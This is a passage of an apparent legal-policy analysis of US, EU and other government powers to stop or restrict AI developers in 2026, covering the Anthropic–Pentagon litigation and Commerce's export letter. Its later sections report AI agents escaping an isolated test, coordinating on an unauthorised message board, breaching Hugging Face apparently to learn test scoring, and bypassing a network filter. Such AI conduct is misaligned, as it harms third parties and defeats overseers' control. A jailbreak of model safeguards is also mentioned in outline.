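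The allocation power is more promising, because allocating a facility to one use can mean denying it to another. The President may allocate "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary for the national defence. There are two precedents for using an allocation power to stop an activity. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close, relying on a wartime statute whose allocation clause the Defense Production Act closely follows. In April 2020 the federal disaster agency used the Act's own allocation power to ban unapproved exports of masks and gloves. LawAI writes that nobody had used the allocation power since the Cold War, but Rozenshtein says that both the Trump and Biden administrations used it in the pandemic, and the 2020 export rule supports him.

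In both cases the government was responding to a shortage. It closed the gold mines so that miners and machines could go to copper and other metals needed for the war, and it kept the masks for American hospitals. Nobody claimed that gold or masks were dangerous. Under the Act, the President may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if the material is scarce and essential to defence. A government could copy the gold-mine order by moving a developer's chips to military work, which would stop the training run as a side effect. If it only wanted the chips to stand idle, it would be using a law about shortages to deal with a danger, much as the CDC used a law about disinfection to deal with evictions.

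IEEPA barely applies to an American company training a model on American machines. A lawyer could argue that the company's foreign investors have an interest in its property, but shareholders do not normally own a company's computers, and the emergency would still have to come substantially from abroad. The case for using IEEPA would be stronger if a foreign government had stolen access to the training run or was paying for it.

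The emergency section of the Communications Act of 1934 would be of limited use against an AI developer. Section 606(c) lets the President, after proclaiming a national emergency, close radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. Computers emit some, and LawAI notes that the wording could arguably cover most of the machines in a data centre. But a device must also be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", a phrase aimed at signals that could guide enemy aircraft. The government would have to argue that a computer qualifies because the AI system on it could help somebody navigate. No President has used the power in this way. Section 606(d) lets the President close facilities for wire communication if there is a war or a threat of one. This might justify cutting a data centre off from the internet, but the machines inside could continue training.

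Developers could also agree among themselves to stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry in September 2026 to slow down deliberately. Lawyers now advise developers on the antitrust risks of such pacts, for example in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). Section 708 of the Defense Production Act was designed for this problem and gives companies a defence against antitrust suits for what they do under a voluntary agreement that the President has approved. LawAI thinks such an agreement could include a pause or a limit on the growth of training runs. This is probably the soundest route to a pause under existing law, but any developer can refuse to join.

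### Securing a model's weights

A government might fear that spies or criminals will steal a model's weights, or that the model itself will copy them elsewhere. Export-control law lets it restrict the transfer of weights to foreigners, including foreign employees inside the United States. Section 705 lets it ask how a developer protects the weights, and Title III might let it pay for better protection. It could also require specific safeguards as a condition of a contract. None of these is a general power to make a developer improve its domestic security, and theft laws punish the thief but don't require the owner to protect the weights.

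Officials also cannot simply take custody of the weights. Title II of the Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A President who seized a developer's servers would therefore face much the same argument that defeated Truman, that Congress had considered this power and chosen not to provide it.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has extra powers in a "significant incident", one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, or public health and safety, among other things. Ball and Frazier think that the wide release of a model with strong hacking abilities would probably qualify. The agency can act before an attack if a specific incident is likely to be imminent. It could then draw on a special fund to help public bodies and companies find weaknesses, analyse malicious software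 and protect their networks. This would help potential victims if a model's weights had leaked, but it gives the agency no authority over the developer.

| Task | Best candidate | Where it fails | Likely to survive in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | Defense Production Act, Title VII (section 705) | No court has ruled on continuing reports about AI | Probably |
| Require testing | Conditions on federal contracts | A developer can give up federal work | Probably, for contractors |
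| Take priority on computing power | Defense Production Act, Title I priority orders | A developer that does not sell computing time may refuse | Yes, against a cloud company |
| Stop a release | Export-control law | Weak against domestic release and open publication | Partly |
| Stop a training run | Defense Production Act, Title I allocation | Congress wrote it for shortages, not dangerous work | Doubtful |
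| Secure the weights | Export-control law and contract conditions | No general duty to protect weights at home | Partly |

The judgments in the last column assume that the Defense Production Act remains in force.

### Free speech and property

Even with a suitable statute, the government would have to answer constitutional objections. The First Amendment makes it very hard to forbid a publication in advance (a "prior restraint"). In the 1990s courts struck down export rules that stopped people publishing encryption software, holding that source code can be protected expression. Model weights are harder to defend as expression, because people cannot read them and they serve only to make a computer do something. LawAI therefore thinks the argument for restricting weights may be stronger than for other software.

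Judges have occasionally allowed a prior restraint on dangerous technical knowledge. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after others had published similar material, so no higher court decided whether he was right. The Atomic Energy Act also expressly allowed such an injunction, and no equivalent statute exists for AI models.

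This objection is weaker against an order to stop training than against an order not to publish, because an order to stop training restricts the use of machines before there is anything to publish. A developer could reply that training involves many choices about what a model should say, but that argument would be much stronger against an order to retrain the model. An order to remove the model's refusals to help with mass surveillance, for example, could force the company to express values it rejects. Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised some choices made by algorithms as protected expression, but several justices questioned how far the principle goes.

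The property objection is usually a claim for money, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes but does not prevent a taking that a statute authorises. The owners of the closed gold mines sought payment, but the Supreme Court refused it in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), mainly because the government had never taken possession of the mines. A developer told to leave its data centre idle for a few weeks would have similar trouble getting paid. It would have a better claim if officials took its model weights or revealed them to others, since the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property and that disclosing them can be a taking.

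For a government in a hurry, a developer's speech claim is a more immediate obstacle than a property claim. A court may grant an injunction within days if the speech claim is good, whereas a good property claim may instead lead to a large compensation payment some years later.

### Whether existing law is enough

Officials who say existing law is enough have mostly been talking about punishment. According to Mehr News' *ترامپ نیروی هوش مصنوعی ایجاد میکند*, which relays a Reuters report, Trump called more laws unnecessary and said the government could deal with wrongdoing through the existing criminal and civil justice system. In November the Justice Department announced a task force to organise its AI cases, and in December it issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' AI compliance. Neither step creates an offence, a point STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate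 Risk* (2026) makes about the guidance. A developer can carry out a dangerous training run without breaking any law, in which case prosecutors have nothing to charge until something goes wrong.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and vice-chair of the White House task force on AI, makes the broader claim that existing laws are more than sufficient. He cites his own reading and the opinion of the FTC's chairman, according to Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026). The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that on 4 November he promised an account, within a week or two, of all the laws that apply to AI developers. He warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might write a rule that killed the industry. The task force does not seem to have published the account by early December. Michael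 has a reason to say existing law is enough, because he wants to keep Congress from legislating, just as officials in 2008 had a reason to say they lacked the legal power to rescue Lehman. His claim deserves the same suspicion until the list is public.

The law professor Zephyr Teachout, a critic of the industry, reaches a similar conclusion in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argues that developers are announcing plans for products that would be "illegally dangerous" under existing law, and that they are seeking special rules to escape it. She may be right that a company invites a lawsuit when it predicts that its own product will cause a catastrophe. But a judge asked to stop the work would still want evidence about a particular model, and outsiders rarely have such evidence.

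The 2024 memorandum gives officials less support than its length suggests. It deliberately includes readings that would face serious legal challenges, and its short answer to whether existing powers can support a full system of AI oversight is "no". Ball and Frazier agree with that answer but differ from the memorandum on how much partial oversight the Defense Production Act could support. The memorandum gives weight to the Act's broad wording, while Ball and Frazier look to the purpose Congress had for that wording and expect courts to do the same. After the eviction and tariff rulings, their prediction about courts seems safer, at least for orders that restrict a company.

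Both works are mainly about permanent systems of vetting or licensing, however, and an emergency order to one developer would be narrower. A judge might not regard a two-week halt at one company as a decision of vast economic significance. The major questions doctrine would then not apply, and the government would need only the better reading of the statute. But the company could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the same reading would let the President halt any of its competitors, or any factory whose product he thought dangerous.

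Even if it eventually lost in court, the government might also get the halt it needed first. Rozenshtein expects that a developer served with an order under Title I would comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. If a judge were frightened enough to wait for fuller argument before ruling, the halt might last for weeks. That would be enough time to contain a misbehaving model, but of little use to a government that wanted developers to stop until safety research caught up.

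Anthropic evidently sees a gap in existing law. In late November, Amodei asked Congress to create a power to block training or deployment under certain conditions, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). This is modest evidence about what the law now allows, because a company may have several reasons to want a new law, such as hoping it will be milder than an improvised order.

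A ruling on the allocation clause would come closest to settling the dispute. For that to happen, a President would have to order a developer to stop a training run inside the United States because the run was dangerous, without claiming to need the chips for anything else, and an appeals court or the Supreme Court would have to decide whether Title I allows the order. If the government won, the ruling would show that Trump was largely right, because the clause could then cover releases and security too. If it lost because of the clause's wording, the ruling would support Ball and Frazier, and Congress could respond with a clearer statute. A clearer statute might not help if the developer won on free speech grounds instead.

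## How the American government acted against AI developers in 2026

No President seems to have ordered a developer to stop a training run yet, so the meaning of the allocation clause is still a matter of opinion. But the Trump administration acted twice against one developer, Anthropic, in 2026. In February it threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company, then used its powers over government purchasing instead. In June the Commerce Department used export-control law, and Anthropic switched off two of its models worldwide the same evening. In July AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems, and the government apparently issued no orders in response.

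### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person approving the strike. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see what the military asked Claude to do. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that the law on surveillance had not caught up with AI.

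Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an undisputed account of the meeting. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats do not fit together well, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

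Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and neither he nor Trump named a statute.

Agencies complied with Trump's post at once. The government's personnel office blocked Claude "effective immediately", the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and by the next day the nuclear regulator had refused a request to use Claude. As customers, the agencies could stop using Claude without anyone else's cooperation.

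The Pentagon gave its legal grounds the following week, in letters from Hegseth that reached Anthropic on 4 March and relied on two procurement statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert them through its products. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains, which Notice & Comment describes as rarely used. The Pentagon never invoked the Defense Production Act, so no court has considered whether the Act can make a company supply a version of its product that it does not offer.

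### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued on 9 March in a federal court in San Francisco and in the federal appeals court in Washington, because the statutes assign challenges to different courts.

| Measure in 2026 | Legal basis | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's ban on use by federal agencies, 27 February | None named | Blocked on 26 March; ruled unconstitutional on 27 August |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, 27 February | None named | Blocked on 26 March; ruled beyond his authority on 27 August |
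| Exclusion from national security systems, 3 March | Section 3252 | Blocked on 26 March; ruled unlawful on 27 August |
| Exclusion from Pentagon procurement, 3 March | Section 4713 | Left in force on 8 April; upheld on 25 September |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. In August, after seeing the Pentagon's records, she made it permanent. The entire justification for the designation was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dated one business day after Hegseth had announced the designation. Michael called Anthropic a hostile company and an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that they were "very close".

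The government also changed its account of the danger. In a sworn statement on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and government lawyers later argued that the real risk was a sabotaged update. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and that they should have given the company a chance to respond before acting. She also held that section 3252 did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business.

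Anthropic lost one argument that matters for future emergencies, that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave the President the power to order every agency to drop a supplier. It relied on the steel seizure case, but Lin said the company had mentioned the procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his powers. Trump's order failed instead because of his motive and the lack of any hearing. The same order would probably have had a much better chance if the President had given Anthropic notice and cited a security reason that his own officials believed.

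The Washington judges were more deferential, refusing in April to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict. The same three judges upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add more.

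The majority could say it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions because the statutes use different words. Section 3252 covers an adversary who might "sabotage" a system or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 includes the phrase "otherwise manipulate", which the majority took to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, almost any supplier that decides how its own software behaves is a potential risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had not meant "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. Her reading seems closer to the rest of the statute, which concerns sabotage and malicious functions.

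On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Morse thinks it will probably rehear this case too (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the San Francisco case, Axios expected the government to appeal (2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

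For now the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own work and from work that contractors do for it, but not from the rest of the government. This is much less than Hegseth announced in February. He had originally wanted Claude without restrictions, and there is no sign that Anthropic ever agreed to that. By April other officials were negotiating for access to Mythos, a newer Anthropic model very good at finding security flaws, and news reports in the court record said that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

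### The letter of 12 June

On 2 June Trump signed the executive order that set up voluntary reviews of advanced models. A week later Anthropic announced two such models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos for general use, with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. Anthropic had worked on these safeguards with the government and outside testers for several weeks.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Such a letter tells one company that it needs a licence for specified exports, and the department can send one without publishing a rule or consulting anyone. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*,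 a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times, quotes this demand from a copy of the letter. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the restriction.

Lutnick had not told Anthropic to stop serving Americans, a point that CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* also makes. The worldwide shutdown followed in several steps:

1. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. Lawyers call this a deemed export.
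2. Lutnick's letter applied the same idea to people who merely used the models over the internet, although the weights stayed on the company's servers.
3. A Canadian using Fable from Toronto therefore needed a licence, and so did a French engineer at Anthropic's own offices.
4. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as The Next Web (2026) explains, so any request might come from a foreign person and expose the company to penalties.
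5. The only safe way to comply that evening was to refuse everybody.

Anthropic disabled both models within hours. Its older models stayed available.

### The reported danger and Anthropic's reply

The government has not published its reasons, but several reports agree on the outline. A researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning to officials. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a frenzied few days inside the administration afterwards. The fear was that anyone who knew the jailbreak could use Fable to find unrepaired security flaws and write working attacks on them. If officials believed this, they had reason to hurry, because Anthropic put the model's users in the hundreds of millions and a jailbreak can spread online within hours.

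Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much less alarming problem. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It also said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. Anthropic added that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so requiring developers to withdraw a model after each one would halt all new releases.

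Both positions are plausible. A request to find and fix a flaw looks harmless, but hackers also start by looking for flaws, so a model that readily complies may expose some of the capabilities the safeguards were meant to protect. On the other hand, if cheaper models could do the same work, withdrawing Fable protected nobody. The most important question is whether the jailbreak could unlock skills that only Mythos had. Anthropic denied this but had an obvious commercial interest in doing so, and the government never showed outsiders the evidence that could have settled it. Officials lifted the order within three weeks, which suggests they came to think the danger was limited or that Anthropic could manage it, but does not show that they were wrong to worry on 12 June.

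### The legal theory

Lutnick cited two sources of authority, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in an analysis on Mondaq. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the department's regulations lets it require one company to get a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

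Mayer Brown calls the use of these powers unprecedented in several ways. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The Act defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not identify one. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but his letter applied equally to Canadians and Chinese officers.

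The objection about remote access is the most serious. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that letting a foreigner use software on a remote server is not an export if the software stays on the server. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and much of the cloud industry relies on them. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote use. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that the department did not already have that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to clarify a power that an agency may already have.

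The government could reasonably have replied that the opinions were about ordinary cloud software, which mostly supplies computing power, whereas a model that writes a working attack on request gives its users something closer to technical knowledge. The deemed export rule already covers people who carry nothing abroad, because it concerns what they learn. But an agency that abandons a 17-year-old position normally has to acknowledge the change and explain it, and Lutnick apparently did neither in his letter. Even a convincing explanation would not have justified a licence rule for every country under a regulation aimed at a few.

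This legal theory was therefore improvised. A company with good lawyers could have challenged it on several grounds, but Anthropic chose to negotiate.

### How the restriction ended

Anthropic held virtual meetings with officials, and its technical staff visited the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Reddie quotes. He had decided that "appropriate safeguards" would allow "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. An annex listed these partners, which operated or defended critical infrastructure. The exemption included their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick exempted no one from the restriction on Fable 5, the model most customers had been using.

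On the same day another developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, said it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. It had given the government the partners' names. Lutnick had not sent this company a public order, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products in one evening. The letter to Anthropic may well have made other developers feel less free to decline the voluntary process created on 2 June.

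The government lifted the directive on 30 June, 18 days after sending it.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

The only known legal challenge to the directive came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds software for trial lawyers. Legion was using Fable 5 to develop its products, and some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. It sued in Washington on 23 June, eleven days after the shutdown, and asked the court to cancel the directive. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", arguing that no company in such a fast-moving field could recover the lost time.

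Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, the sanctions law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). To have standing, it also had to show that the government had caused its injury, because Lutnick's letter was addressed to Anthropic and Anthropic had switched off the model. Legion's lawyers wrote in the complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that Anthropic had made no independent decision and had complied "under threat of enforcement consequences". That probably would have been enough for the Canadian programmers, but it is less clear for Legion's American staff, whom the letter did not mention.

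The 2018 Act also made a challenge harder, because it exempts most decisions under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A challenger therefore has to show that officials went beyond their powers altogether or violated the Constitution, and a failure to explain the decision is not enough. Anthropic won much of its case against the Pentagon by showing how weak the official reasoning was, but that argument might not have been available under the 2018 Act.

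*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims after the government rescinded the directive. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether using a model remotely is an export, or on whether the Commerce Department can issue the same directive to another developer.

Anthropic had sued the Pentagon within ten days, but it did not challenge Lutnick. The June letter carried criminal penalties, and the models would have had to stay off while a judge considered the case. The company had also recently filed for a stock market listing at a valuation above $900 billion, and a long fight over its best products would have alarmed investors. Talks offered a quicker way to end the restriction. A spokesperson said during the restriction that Anthropic was "grateful to the administration" for trying to resolve it.

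### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, hackers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that the intruders had probably been a swarm of its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what it believed was an isolated environment.

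METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

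An AI system had escaped its developer's control and damaged a third party, which is close to the kind of emergency people have in mind when they call for a government power to halt AI development. Yet the government seems to have issued no order to OpenAI. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

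OpenAI stopped some of its own work instead. *Path to Astra* (2026), published by the company, describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Within days OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved giving them tools, until it was confident in new safeguards. The Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Later that month Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

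These pauses went further than anything the government had ordered, because they stopped training and not just access to finished models. But OpenAI decided what to pause, when and for how long. It announced the August pause four weeks after discovering what its agents had done. Its competitors had no duty to pause too, which limits how long any company is likely to stay paused.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It gives the government no power to stop anything. A company that broke it would risk some embarrassment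 and perhaps the kind of attention Anthropic received in June.

A lack of legal power probably did not prevent the government from acting in July. Trump said in September that existing law let him control dangerous AI, and he promised on the day of the accord never to "stifle" the industry. No draft order or legal memorandum has emerged to suggest that officials wanted to stop OpenAI but could not. A halt would also have been less useful because the attack had ended a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Officials lacked information on 13 July, and a duty on OpenAI to report escaped agents within hours would have helped more than a power to close its data centres.

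### How much the government could have compelled

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule could fairly cite the June letter as support for their argument. Officials wanted Fable off the market, found a statute that nobody had used in this way, and within hours got more than they had asked for. The restriction ended before any judge examined it. The Washington court also deferred to the Pentagon during a military conflict, as Posner and Vermeule would expect.

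The San Francisco case is harder for them to explain. Lin blocked a presidential order and a Defense Secretary's decision within a month, while that conflict was still going on and without waiting for the President to become unpopular. The government obeyed. The measures she blocked had the weakest basis in statute, and the designation whose statutory wording most favored the government survived, which is how the crisis lawyers would expect law to work.

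The choice of statute also mattered in June. Export law gave Lutnick a way to restrict foreigners' access, and Americans lost access too only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider controls that check users' nationality. A developer with such controls can respond to the same letter by cutting off foreigners and continuing to serve Americans. Officials who needed a domestic shutdown would then have to find another law.

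A similar letter could still hamper development, even though export law does not regulate training a model in the United States. The letter would bar foreign employees from the controlled technology, and Mayer Brown warns that this could apply to the people who build and maintain a company's AI systems. A developer with many foreign researchers might have to suspend a project for lack of staff. The project could continue if the developer had enough American citizens and permanent residents to finish it, because the rule on deemed exports does not cover them.

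Both episodes with Anthropic also strengthen the argument for keeping legal limits despite their drawbacks. Lin found that officials had used a national security statute in March to punish a critic, and in June the same administration restricted the same company's products without giving a reason. No public evidence shows that the June letter was retaliation, and the warning from Amazon is a more likely explanation. But because Lutnick did not have to explain himself, outsiders cannot rule out retaliation. Anthropic nevertheless said on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

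## Powers over AI developers in the European Union, Britain, China and American states

The European Union has roughly the kind of statute that Anthropic asked for in June. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models, and it can call on them to withdraw a model from the European market. Chinese regulators can suspend an AI service under several laws. British ministers would have to rely on general emergency law. The American states with frontier AI laws require reports or audits, but those laws give no official the power to order a halt.

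### From a question to a withdrawal in the European Union

The Commission's AI Office supervises the model providers. It can move through four steps, and may hold informal talks with the company before each of the first three.

1. Under Article 91 it requests documents and information, stating the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines.
2. Under Article 92 it evaluates the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It may do this if the company's answers were insufficient, or to investigate a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.
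3. Under Article 93 the Commission requests measures, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.
4. Under Article 101 it fines the company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

When officials evaluate a model under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), they may demand its weights, its source code and access to the machines that host it. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what they tested. American officials have no comparable power over a developer that does not sell to the government.

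Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to withdraw a model "where necessary and appropriate", which is a vague standard. The Commission can request safety measures only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on withdrawal contains no such condition. Read literally, the article would let the Commission request the withdrawal of a model it had never evaluated. A court would probably still expect some evidence, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

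The power is also stronger than the word "request" suggests, because the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. But the Act provides no other sanction against a model provider. A company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk a fine of €1.5 billion, which it might pay if it thought the model was worth more.

None of these articles sets a minimum time for ordering a withdrawal, though arranging access and testing a model would probably take weeks. Before fining a company, the Commission must give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The implementing regulation adds a faster route for urgent cases that risk serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission may then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, based only on a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act.

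This power to order interim measures is the closest thing in European law to an emergency power over a model, but its legal basis is open to challenge. Articles 92, 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures. They let the Commission set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, and a developer could argue that a power to ban its product overnight goes beyond that. The EU wrote the equivalent power over online platforms into the Digital Services Act itself. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only explains how to do so quickly. A company that sued would also have to ask the EU's General Court to suspend the order, because filing a case does not suspend it.

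The interim power is also limited to breaches of the Act, so it would not cover a company that had followed every rule and still built something dangerous. The Commission would then have to use Article 93 in the ordinary way.

### What the Commission has done so far

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their escaped agents before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect a few days later. Its first formal requests for information followed on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered security, outside testing and monitoring of models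 after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over actual incidents before. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) reports that she admitted officials had learned of some cases from the press.

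By late November the Commission had announced no evaluation, fine or restriction. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use the full range of powers, up to removal from the market.

The Commission could already be evaluating models on sale in Europe, so a lack of legal power does not explain this slow start very well, at least for those models. The Commission may not be ready. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September it was still building secure environments for testing models. Politics may also matter. Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) reports that after the Commission decided to fine Google €890 million under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay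 "a very big price". Without internal records, outsiders can't tell which reason matters more.

### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI's report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) uses this finding to ask whether the AI Act covers models that a company never releases.

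Developers have a good argument that the EU's AI Act does not cover models they have not yet released. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and it defines making a model available as supplying it there in the course of a commercial activity. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act also exempts testing before release, though Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that this exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions.

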